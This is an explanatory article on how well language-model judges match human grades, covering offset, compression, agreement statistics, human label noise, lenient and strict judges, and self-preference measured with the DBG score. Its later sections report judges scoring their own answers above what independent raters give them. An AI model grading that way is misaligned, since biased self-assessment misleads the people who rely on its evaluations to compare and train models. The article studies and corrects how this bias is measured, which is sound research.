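# How untuned language models overrate answers, including their own, and what fine-tuning on human judgements changes

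## What does it mean for a language model judge to be calibrated?

A language model judge is a large language model that grades text, usually answers written by another language model. Researchers use judges to compare models, and developers use them to produce training signals for new ones, mostly because human grading is slow and specialists are expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a price of up to $500 an hour for labels from an oncologist.

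A judge's grades are useful only if they can stand in for human grades, and calibration is part of what makes that possible. Roughly, a judge is calibrated if its 4 means the same as a human rater's 4.

Judges work in two main formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a score or a verdict such as "correct". In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie. Either prompt can include a reference answer to check against. A pointwise prompt can be very short:

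> Rate the answer below from 1 (useless) to 5 (excellent). Reply with the number only. Question: Why does ice float? Answer: Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it.

The model's reply, such as "4", is the score. This prompt doesn't specify how strict to be, how often people give a 5, or what separates a 3 from a 4. The model's training fills those gaps, so the score depends on which training the model has had.

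### Two meanings of "base model"

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. It can then continue a text, but it may well follow a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good replies, and often then on which replies people prefer. This produces the kind of chat model most people have used.

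In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show a model inputs with target outputs and adjust its weights to make the targets more likely. Developers commonly use SFT for instruction tuning, but they can also use it to train a judge. The inputs are then answers to grade, and the targets are, for example, scores that people gave.

Papers on judges use "base model" in two ways. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a model with pretraining only, as opposed to its chat version. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) uses it for a model before fine-tuning on judgements. A chat model not trained to judge is therefore a base model in the second sense but not the first, and a result about one kind of model need not hold for the other.

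A *pretrained-only model* has had no instruction tuning. An *untuned judge* is any model, chat model or not, that serves as a judge without training on examples of judging. A *tuned judge* has had that training.

### Five answers, three judges

Suppose human raters give five answers the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three judges score the same answers.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
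| Scores | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 |
| Mean error (offset) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Spread, relative to the human scores | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Distance between score distributions | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | undefined | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Exact agreement | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The *offset* is the judge's average score minus the average human score. A and B both average 4 where the humans average 3, so both have an offset of +1. A positive offset is called *inflation*, but offsets can also be negative. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge set-ups, most of them untuned, with workers who rated AI output for their own occupations, and 29 gave lower scores on average than the workers did. Some papers, such as *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), subtract the other way round, which reverses the sign.

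*Compression* means using a much narrower range of scores than the human raters use. B fits the whole scale between 3 and 5. In a real case from *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Mistral Large 2, an untuned judge, rated the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5. It never gave a 1 and hardly ever a 5, although the median human rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

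*Discrimination* is how well a judge's scores separate better answers from worse ones. B's discrimination is perfect and A has none.

Only B's scores can be converted into the human scores. The rule 2x − 5 turns them into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. No rule applied to A's scores can do this, because all five are the same and would stay the same after conversion. Subtracting 1 would remove A's offset, but A would then give every answer a 3.

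C has no offset and uses the full scale, but it puts two pairs of neighbouring answers in the wrong order. A rule that swapped them back would fit these five answers, but we would have no reason to expect it to work on a sixth.

*Score calibration* means that answers a judge gives any particular score should get about the same score from people on average. For example, answers the judge scores 2 should average about 2 from people. *Probability calibration* means that the judge's probabilities should match how often people accept the answers. If the judge gives a set of answers an 80% chance of being acceptable, people should accept about 80% of them. The model may state this probability in words, or it can be read from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

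### What each measure misses

Write hᵢ for the human score of answer i, jᵢ for the judge's score, and n for the number of answers. The offset is the mean error:

mean error = (1/n) Σ (jᵢ − hᵢ)

Errors in opposite directions cancel, so C's mean error is zero. A judge that compresses its scores into a narrow range can also have a small mean error. In Lyu and Thompson's audit, the untuned judge GPT-OSS-120B had a mean error of +0.12 on a nine-point scale. But its scores bunched near 7, the threshold for acceptable work, and it passed 78.4% of the responses, while the workers passed 61.1%.

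Mean absolute error (MAE) stops the cancelling:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |jᵢ − hᵢ|

C's misplaced answers now show up, but a judge can get a low mean absolute error (MAE) by staying close to the human average. If people give mostly 3s and 4s, a judge that always returns 3.5 will have a small MAE even though its scores don't separate better answers from worse ones.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) therefore adds a distance between the two distributions of scores, which is the average number of points the judge's scores would have to move to reproduce the human distribution. This distance exposes the judge that always gives 3.5, but not C. C gives four of the five answers the wrong score, yet its distance is zero because it uses each score exactly once, as the humans do.

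Rank correlation looks only at order. Spearman's version, where dᵢ is the difference between an answer's rank in the human ordering and in the judge's, and there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

For C, the squared differences add up to 4, which gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. B gets a perfect 1.0 even though its scores are offset and compressed.

In an example from Lyu and Thompson, a worker with paralegal experience rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rank correlation is perfect, but with a pass mark of 7, the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. A judge that ranks answers much as a human does can also misjudge the size of the differences between them. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge's ranking correlated at 0.77 with a human rater's, but the quality gap it reported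 was 2.8 times as large as the human's. That comparison used only one rater and 20 pairs, so it shows that the problem can happen but is little evidence of how common it is.

Ties also cause problems for Spearman's ρ. It is undefined for A, which gives every answer the same score, and a hundred answers scored on a five-point scale must contain many ties. One remedy is to take the pairs of answers that people scored differently and give the judge 1 for the right order, 0 for the wrong order and ½ for a tie. A then averages 0.5, the same as coin-flipping. Llama-3.3-70B, another untuned judge in Lyu and Thompson's audit, gave different scores in only 5.1% of these pairs. It ordered 63.1% of that 5.1% correctly, but its accuracy over all the pairs, with ties counted as ½, was 0.507.

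For verdicts and categories, the obvious measure is the percentage of cases in which judge and human agree. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if judge and human each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

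Thakur and colleagues show why the correction matters. They gave 400 trivia questions to nine models, some pretrained-only and some instruction-tuned, and had thirteen judges mark the answers correct or incorrect. The judges were ten untuned chat models from 2023 and 2024, one tuned judge (JudgeLM 7B), and two simple string-matching rules. The task was easy for people. When three human graders checked 1,200 answers, they matched their majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

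Percentage agreement was high for nearly every judge. Llama-3 8B agreed with the humans on well over 80% of answers, yet it scored all nine models higher than the humans did, by between 6 and 26 points. The paper also reports gaps of more than 10 points for judges with over 90% agreement. That is impossible on a single set of yes-or-no verdicts, because the gap in scores can't exceed the share of disagreements. Presumably the agreement figure is an average over several models and the gap belongs to one of them. Even on a single set, a judge with 90% agreement can be 10 points off if all its errors go the same way.

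Humans marked 91.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers correct. A judge that marked every answer correct would therefore agree with them 91.5% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

Thakur and colleagues prefer a relative of kappa, Scott's pi. It has the same form, but computes pₑ from the pooled labels of both raters:

pₑ = Σₖ ((nₖ₁ + nₖ₂) / 2N)²

where nₖ₁ and nₖ₂ count how often each rater used label k on N items. Their argument is that Cohen's kappa takes each rater's own mix of labels as given, and so partly excuses the difference in strictness that one wants to measure. The five-answer example bears this out: A's kappa is 0, but its pi is −0.33. In the trivia study, judges with a pi above 0.8 stayed within about 5 points of the human score. (One appendix of the paper prints Cohen's formula under Scott's name. At high agreement the two are nearly equal, so this matters little for the best judges.)

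Both coefficients ignore how far apart two labels are, so C gets the same kappa as A even though C is never wrong by more than a point. Weighted versions, or measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, suit graded scales better because they can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement. A judge with a low coefficient can still rank models well. A crude string-matching rule, which checks whether the response contains a reference answer, had a pi of only 0.64 and scored every model 10 to 22 points too low, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as the humans did, with a correlation of 0.99.

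Raw agreement is still a common headline figure. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 untuned judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with expert preferences between pairs of answers. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51.

Chance agreement explains only part of that gap, because the raw figure also leaves out the items that the experts called a tie. If the labels split evenly between first answer, second answer and tie, as Norman and colleagues describe, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement with ties included. Roughly half the gap would then come from leaving out the ties.

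The Brier score applies to probabilities. With pᵢ for the judge's probability that an answer is acceptable, and yᵢ equal to 1 if people accept it and 0 if they don't,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, but the score doesn't show the source of the error because it combines probability calibration with discrimination. If a human score of 4 or 5 counts as acceptable, people accept two of the five answers in the earlier example. A judge that gives every answer a 40% chance of being acceptable has perfect probability calibration, but it can't tell any answer from any other. Its Brier score is 0.24. A judge that says 70% for the two good answers and 30% for the three bad ones is too cautious, so its probability calibration is off, yet it scores 0.09. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead uses log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily but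 also combines calibration with discrimination.

Good score calibration doesn't guarantee good probabilities either. Lyu and Thompson rescaled their judges' scores to predict the average worker rating, then counted responses that reached 7 as acceptable. The resulting share of acceptable work was off by 10.7 percentage points for the median judge. Fitting the probability of acceptance directly reduced the overall error to 0.1 points or less. But, as with judge A, this low error doesn't show that the judge is informative, because a constant fitted to the workers' labels did about as well without any judge.

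None of the formulas above can detect self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than they deserve. Detecting it also requires knowing which answers the judge wrote and having an independent measure of each answer's quality.

### The human scores are noisy too

All these measures treat the human score as the truth. But two people often score the same answer differently, and one person may score it differently on different days. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites published figures of 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench, 66% on the public voting site Chatbot Arena, and kappas of 0.3 to 0.6 for subjective ratings of generated text.

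Random error in human scores limits how closely a judge's scores can correlate with them. Suppose each human score is the answer's real quality plus a random error that averages zero, and let r be the share of the variance in human scores that comes from real quality. A judge that reported the real quality perfectly would then have an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of only √r with the human scores. If r is 0.5, the limit is about 0.71.

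Errors that average zero don't change the human mean, so, as Lyu and Thompson point out, random disagreement among raters can lower a correlation but can't explain an offset, which is a steady difference in averages. Random error can explain some compression, because it widens the spread of human scores. The same perfect judge would show 0.71 of the human spread and look mildly compressed. Where each answer has a single human rating, as in Lyu and Thompson's data, this effect may account for some of the apparent compression, but it could not produce a judge like A.

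Correlation can also be misleadingly low when human scores barely vary. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) examines judges that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Human and judge scores correlated at 0.78 to 0.87 on non-matching pairs but only 0.23 to 0.41 on matching ones. The humans had scored every matching pair high, and with so little variation in their scores, we can't infer much about the judges from the low correlation.

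Researchers usually estimate the ceiling on a judge's agreement with human ratings by measuring how well individual people do. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 untuned judges with human ratings from 20 datasets. Where several people had rated each item, the researchers repeatedly drew one person's ratings at random, correlated them with the combined ratings, and took the average correlation as an upper bound. For summaries of news articles the bound was 0.62 and GPT-4o reached 0.59, so by this measure it had little room to improve. For one set of chat dialogues the bound was 0.56 and GPT-4o reached only 0.26, a gap that noise in the human ratings can't explain.

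The "upper bound" is the score a judge would need to replace a single rater, and a judge can exceed it. GPT-4o scored 0.78 on a set of recipes with a bound of 0.65. This is possible because a judge may track the average of several people better than any one of them does.

How much of a judge's disagreement with human raters can be explained by the raters' disagreement with one another varies greatly by task. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 between judge and expert on a fine-grained coding task, and 0.54 between two experts. It would be unreasonable to expect 0.8 from the judge there, since the experts don't reach it themselves. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, so a judge that disagreed with them was very probably wrong.

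Noisy labels can also make a judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues had an untuned judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, decide whether one sentence follows from another, on a dataset with five human labels per item. Overall, the judge's agreement with the human majority was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, slightly above the 0.70 among the humans. On the 58% of items where all five people gave the same label, the judge's agreement with the majority was 0.83, compared with 1.00 among the humans. On the most disputed 16%, it was 0.37, compared with 0.04 among the humans.

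The judge matched the humans overall only because the disputed items lowered the human agreement figure. The comparison also favoured the judge, because it was measured against a majority vote, which is a steadier target than the one other person each human was compared with. In a simulation, Elangovan and colleagues found that even random labels could appear to beat human agreement when enough items were in dispute. They advise reporting results separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't.

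That advice matters for ordinary conversation. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each reply, and all five gave the same score to only about a quarter of the replies. Even on those, the judge matched the five-point score 63% of the time, though it matched a two-way verdict 93% of the time.

Some disagreement isn't error, because whether a summary reads well depends partly on the reader. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) takes the whole distribution of human labels as its target instead of assuming a single true label. Calibration also depends on which humans supply the labels. All 11 judges in Bavaresco and colleagues' study correlated better with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings, though the two groups mostly rated different datasets, so the gap may partly reflect the tasks. A judge that looks well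 calibrated against crowd workers may still need another check before it replaces a specialist.

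## Do untuned models score answers too high, or fail to tell them apart?

Many untuned judges both score answers too high and fail to tell them apart, but either fault can occur without the other. Inflated scoring is also less widespread than it once seemed, because many 2026 models score answers lower than people do. Nearly all of this evidence comes from instruction-tuned models, so the findings may not hold for models that have only been pretrained.

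In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared human labels on 29 tasks with those of three instruction-tuned models: Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and Llama-3 70B Instruct. For one task, three people and the three models rated English-to-German translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The human scores were spread over the scale, while the models gave mostly high scores and avoided low ones. Each model matched a human rater's exact score 17% to 19% of the time, while human raters matched each other 30% of the time. Avoiding low scores both raises the average and narrows the range, so it accounts for both inflation and compression in this task.

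Low agreement with human scores doesn't always mean a model scores too high. On the fluency of news summaries, the three models matched the human score only 2.6% to 4.5% of the time. Picking one of five scores at random would match 20% of the time, so the models must have used the scale in a systematically different way from humans, but these figures don't show whether they scored too high or too low.

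On a medical task, the models' agreement with a professional nurse was 6% to 11%. Van den Burg and colleagues explain that the nurse often chose "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious", which is a disagreement about categories rather than leniency. This example probably belongs to a related task about the risk of the patient's question, where agreement was 21% to 43%, because the printed prompt for the medical task has no "non-serious" option. The same models did well on other tasks. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet matched 93% of human labels when it looked for contradictions in one set of reasoning texts.

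*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports scores that are both high and close together. Answers that had won a pairwise comparison often scored above 8 out of 10, but the losing answers scored only slightly lower, and ties were frequent. When the judges rated the same answer ten times, at least 20% of the ratings differed from the most common score. Because the gap between winners and losers is so small, that much variation can easily reverse their order.

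### Reviews that barely change with the quality of the paper

Peer review shows the same problem in what judges write. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, collected 1,683 papers and 6,495 expert reviews from two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. They kept papers whose reviewers largely agreed, sorted them by score into good, borderline and weak, and had five instruction-tuned models review them too. A program then counted the scientific entities (methods, tasks, metrics and so on) in each section of each review. These are the averages for ICLR 2025:

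| | Good papers | Borderline | Weak papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: entities under "weaknesses" | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 |
| GPT-4o: entities under "weaknesses" | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Humans: entities under "strengths" | 6.04 | 4.46 | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o: entities under "strengths" | 6.99 | 7.29 | 7.28 |
| Humans: weaknesses per strength | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o: weaknesses per strength | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

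Human reviewers' weakness sections were 50% larger for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o's were 5.7% larger. If GPT-4o were just a gentler reviewer, it would criticize every paper less but still criticize weak papers more than good ones. At the human rate of growth, its count would have risen from 3.70 to about 5.6. It rose to 3.91, and the balance of criticism to praise hardly changed. Correcting for tone could not recover a paper's quality from counts like these, just as no adjustment could tell answers apart if a judge gave them all a 4.

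Counting entities is a crude measure, since a review with one fatal objection may mention fewer methods than a review with a list of quibbles. The comparison also favours the humans, because the people who wrote the reviews also gave the scores that defined the groups, and a reviewer who gives a low score has to justify it. That may account for part of the 50%, but not for GPT-4o's flat counts. The models' numerical ratings show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues describe them as both compressed and inflated, with borderline and weak papers overrated most.

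Newer models do better on the coarse distinction. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, split equally between rejected papers, papers accepted as posters, and papers accepted as talks, a more selective category. The median human ratings for the three groups were 4, 5.33 and 6.5. GPT-5.4 and Claude both had medians of 4, 6 and 6, and Gemini had 6, 8 and 8.

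Gemini therefore inflated scores by about two points, but the gap between its median scores for rejected and accepted papers was as wide as the other models'. None of the three models separated papers accepted as posters from those accepted as talks. The rating scale may have contributed to that, because each model gave a single rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, while each paper's human score was an average of several reviewers' ratings and could fall between those values.

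### How a judge can be right about good answers and pass most bad ones

When a judge gives verdicts such as "valid" or "invalid", we can measure the share of good answers it accepts and the share of bad answers it rejects. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured both for 14 instruction-tuned models. The models checked feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern the paper calls agreeableness bias.

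This is hard to see from ordinary accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge might accept 96% of valid comments but reject only 25% of invalid ones. Given 925 valid and 75 invalid comments, it would correctly accept 888 and correctly reject 19. Its accuracy would be about 91%, even though it accepted three quarters of the invalid comments.

If g is the true share of good answers, a the acceptance rate for good answers and r the rejection rate for bad ones, the share that the judge reports as good is

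reported share = g·a + (1 − g)(1 − r)

which rearranges to

reported share = (1 − r) + g(a + r − 1)

The factor a + r − 1 shows how much of a real difference survives. For the judge above it is 0.21, so if one model's feedback is valid 10 percentage points more often than another's, the judge reports a gap of 2.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best rejection rate of the 14, at 53.5%, but also the lowest acceptance rate, 83.8%. Its factor is 0.37. If the rates stay the same for every set of feedback, the two judges would report these figures:

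| True share valid | Judge with rates of 96% and 25% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 94.4% | 81.0% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 65.2% |

On the mostly valid feedback, the judge that discriminates better has the larger error, and its estimate is too low. On the mediocre feedback, both judges' estimates are too high. A judge's offset can change sign with the quality of the material even when its way of judging stays the same, so an offset measured on strong answers is a poor guide to the offset on weak ones. The data of Jain and colleagues include a real case of a large underestimate. Human experts found 92.8% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus valid, while the judges' estimates ran from 75.2% to 97.6%. The lowest estimate was off by 17.6 percentage points, the largest error any single judge made on the six sets of feedback that experts had labelled.

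Thakur and colleagues had earlier modelled leniency by assuming that a judge evaluates an answer correctly with probability P_c and otherwise calls it "correct" with a fixed probability P₊, whatever its quality. If a is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and r is the share of wrong answers it rejects, then P_c = a + r − 1. A judge with a = 96% and r = 25% therefore behaves as if it had evaluated 21% of the answers correctly and passed 95% of the rest.

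A much harder checking task shows how far the best models have moved from that. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models on 1,019 recorded runs of AI agents operating computers and phones. Each model had to judge whether the agent had completed its task, and three people had labelled every run. The researchers also picked out 284 hard cases, mostly runs the labellers had at first disagreed on.

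| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Successes accepted (hard cases) | Failures rejected (hard cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Across all the judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Qwen3-VL-30B caught about three of the roughly 200 hard failures, which is barely different from accepting everything. Claude Opus 4.8 had no strong tendency towards either error, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of a few judges that wrongly rejected more runs than they wrongly accepted.

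### Judges that are too strict

The language model judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) was good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its main fault was being stricter than the human reviewers. It marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and two of the researchers checked its verdicts. The researchers accepted 72.0% of the answers, while the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge rejected 97% of the answers the researchers called wrong, but accepted only 85% of those they called right. The paper suggests that it penalized answers that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail.

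Another paper reports a strict judge, but its table of averages doesn't support the claim. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, Shih, Wu and Chen (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to score answers about text, audio, video and images from 0 to 5, and they report that it typically scored 0.1 to 0.3 points below the average of three human raters. The table covers three models in four media, and the judge is clearly below the human average in only six of the twelve combinations. The mean difference over all twelve is about −0.01.

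In the table, the judge's scores separate the three models more widely than people's scores do, which is the opposite of compression. The judge scored Gemini 2.5, the strongest of the three, 0.10 to 0.54 points above the human average in every medium, and mostly scored the other two lower than people did. However, a judge that favoured a model from its own family would produce the same pattern.

Essay grading gives firmer evidence of strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 instruction-tuned models scored 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. Only Llama 3.3 70B was more lenient than the human graders, by 30 points. The other 11 were stricter, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below the humans. Yet all 12 models correlated with the human scores about equally well, at 0.47 to 0.56, so despite large differences in strictness, there was almost no difference in how well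 they told essays apart.

The human scores came from practice-essay websites that don't identify their raters, so the zero point is uncertain. That uncertainty doesn't affect the 219-point spread between the judges.

These judges also compressed the scale without inflating scores overall. They scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that earlier studies had found a similar pull towards the middle of the scale. Noise in the human scores explains some of the compression. But compression was absent or reversed on two of the four sets of English essays that Sunkavalli tested.

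### How much depends on the model, the task and the scale

Models from 2026 still sometimes inflate scores, but it is no longer safe to assume that they will. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on seven sets of essays, dialogues and answers that people had graded. On six of the seven, all three models gave lower average scores than people had. More expensive models from the same companies did too, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had inflated its reviews of conference papers. So a model's leniency on one task is weak evidence of its leniency on another.

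The gap was largest on essays by learners of English. The top two levels held 36.3% of the human labels but no more than 4.2% of the ratings from any of the three judges. Part of that gap comes from rounding. Nearly half of the human averages fell midway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up. The judges also worked from rewritten rubrics, which may have left out conventions that the human raters followed.

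These judges were strict but still inaccurate. On a set of assistant replies, their scores exactly matched the human scores 39% to 55% of the time, while a rule that always gave the same score matched 60% of the time.

In proof grading, some models overrate answers much more than others, and the quality of the proof also matters. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 graded solutions to the 2025 US olympiad using a marking scheme and a verified solution. Some totals were up to 22 times too high, though a ratio like that can exaggerate the problem when the true score is near zero. The grades from o4-mini were much closer to the human ones. The grader in *RefGrader* (2025) gave too many points to proofs worth 0 to 4 out of 7 and was closer to the human grade on better ones.

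Averages can make such graders look more reliable than they are. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader scored 840 solutions by 14 models, and its average grade for each model correlated with the human average at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Errors on single proofs partly cancel in an average, and the paper still recommends human checks for individual grades. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with experts on 48 solutions containing planted errors. No model agreed with the experts as well as two experts agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.89).

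The rating scale itself can shift a model's scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences under various prompts and scales. After conversion to a common scale of 1 to 7, the average offset, ignoring its sign, was only 0.11 points, but changing only the scale moved a judge's offset by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, for instance, the judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint.

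The same ten models also marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer supplied, and were right 96.5% of the time on average. Switching models changed the share of errors that were wrongful acceptances by up to 56.1 percentage points, or roughly a dozen answers, given about 21 errors per judge. The 96.5% may be too high, because the researchers took a verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on it. A mistake that nearly all the judges made would therefore have counted as correct.

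## Do models overrate their own answers more than they deserve?

Some do, but usually only by a few percentage points, and some models underrate their own answers. Many measurements have overstated the bias because they counted a weak judge's mistakes as favouritism.

A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time isn't necessarily biased, since its answers may be better 70% of the time. Studies of self-preference differ mainly in how they get an independent measure of quality. All of them used judges that hadn't been fine-tuned for judging, though nearly all of these judges were instruction-tuned. The results for the few that were only pretrained are much harder to interpret.

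### The DBG score

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts of independent "gold" judges. The DBG score is the difference between the two.

Let δ be the real difference in quality between the judge's own answer and another model's, and let b be the extra credit the judge gives its own. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning, gives

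P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an unbiased judge, b is zero and the probability is σ(δ). Averaging over all the questions and subtracting gives

DBG = mean of σ(δ + b) − mean of σ(δ)

The DBG score is a judge's win rate for its own answers minus the reference judges' win rate for the same answers, which serves as an estimate of how often those answers deserve to win. If a judge picks its own answers 60% of the time and the reference judges pick them 52% of the time, the score is 8 percentage points.

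When the bias b is small and unrelated to the quality gap δ, the score is roughly the average bias multiplied by the average slope of σ. σ is steepest when the answers are equally good. A bias of 0.5 adds 12.2 points when δ = 0 but only 1.8 points when δ = 3, so scores from closely matched and badly matched pairs of models aren't directly comparable.

The derivation also assumes that the judge has no bias about the other model's answer, that the reference judges' own biases are small or cancel out, and that the judge's scores reflect real quality apart from b. The last assumption is the most problematic.

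The reference judges were three models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which decided by majority vote. As a check, people compared two Llama models' answers to 100 questions and agreed with the reference judges on 74 of them, a kappa of only about 0.43. The DBG score depends only on win rates, which were closer, at 63% from people and 66% from the reference judges. But that 3-point gap is as large as many of the DBG scores in the study.

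Chen and colleagues tested pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 on 500 examples from each of three datasets: general requests (AlpacaEval), German-to-English translation, and questions that invite false answers (TruthfulQA). Each model judged every pair of answers in both orders. The pretrained-only models also got two worked examples in the prompt.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The reference judges picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by their standard Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5. The reference judges are necessary because, without them, Qwen would seem slightly biased towards its own answers.

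These are the most striking scores on AlpacaEval (8B means 8 billion parameters, a measure of a model's size):

| Judge | Training | Compared with | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretraining only | Its instruction-tuned version | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | Its pretrained-only version | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretraining only | Llama-3.1-70B | 21.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Pretraining only | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 |
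| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 2.1 |

The first two scores appear to come from the two versions judging each other's answers. Taken at face value, the results show that pretraining alone produces a strong preference for a model's own answers, that instruction tuning removes this preference, and that it is weaker in larger models than in smaller ones.

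### How a poor judge can look like a biased one

Suppose a judge has no self-preference, but decides a share n of its comparisons by flipping a coin and agrees with the reference judges on the rest. If w is the reference judges' win rate for its answers, then

DBG = (1 − n)w + n/2 − w = n(½ − w)

This is positive for any model whose answers usually lose. A bad judge that also writes bad answers will therefore look biased.

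The pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B is in that position. Its instruction-tuned version picked its own answers 82.0% of the time and had a DBG score of 0.2, so the reference judges must have given that version a win rate of 81.8% and the pretrained-only one 18.2%. Adding the pretrained-only model's DBG score of 25.6 to 18.2% gives about 44%, so it picked the other version's answers more often than its own, but less often than the reference judges did. Flipping a coin would have given it a DBG score of 31.8, so weak judging could account for all 25.6 points. Weak judging could also explain the tiny Qwen model's score of 41.7, since its opponent was more than a hundred times its size.

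Random guessing lowers the score for the stronger model in a pair, so it can hide a real bias. That makes the 0.2 for the instruction-tuned Llama hard to interpret too, and undermines the comparison of the 70B and 8B models.

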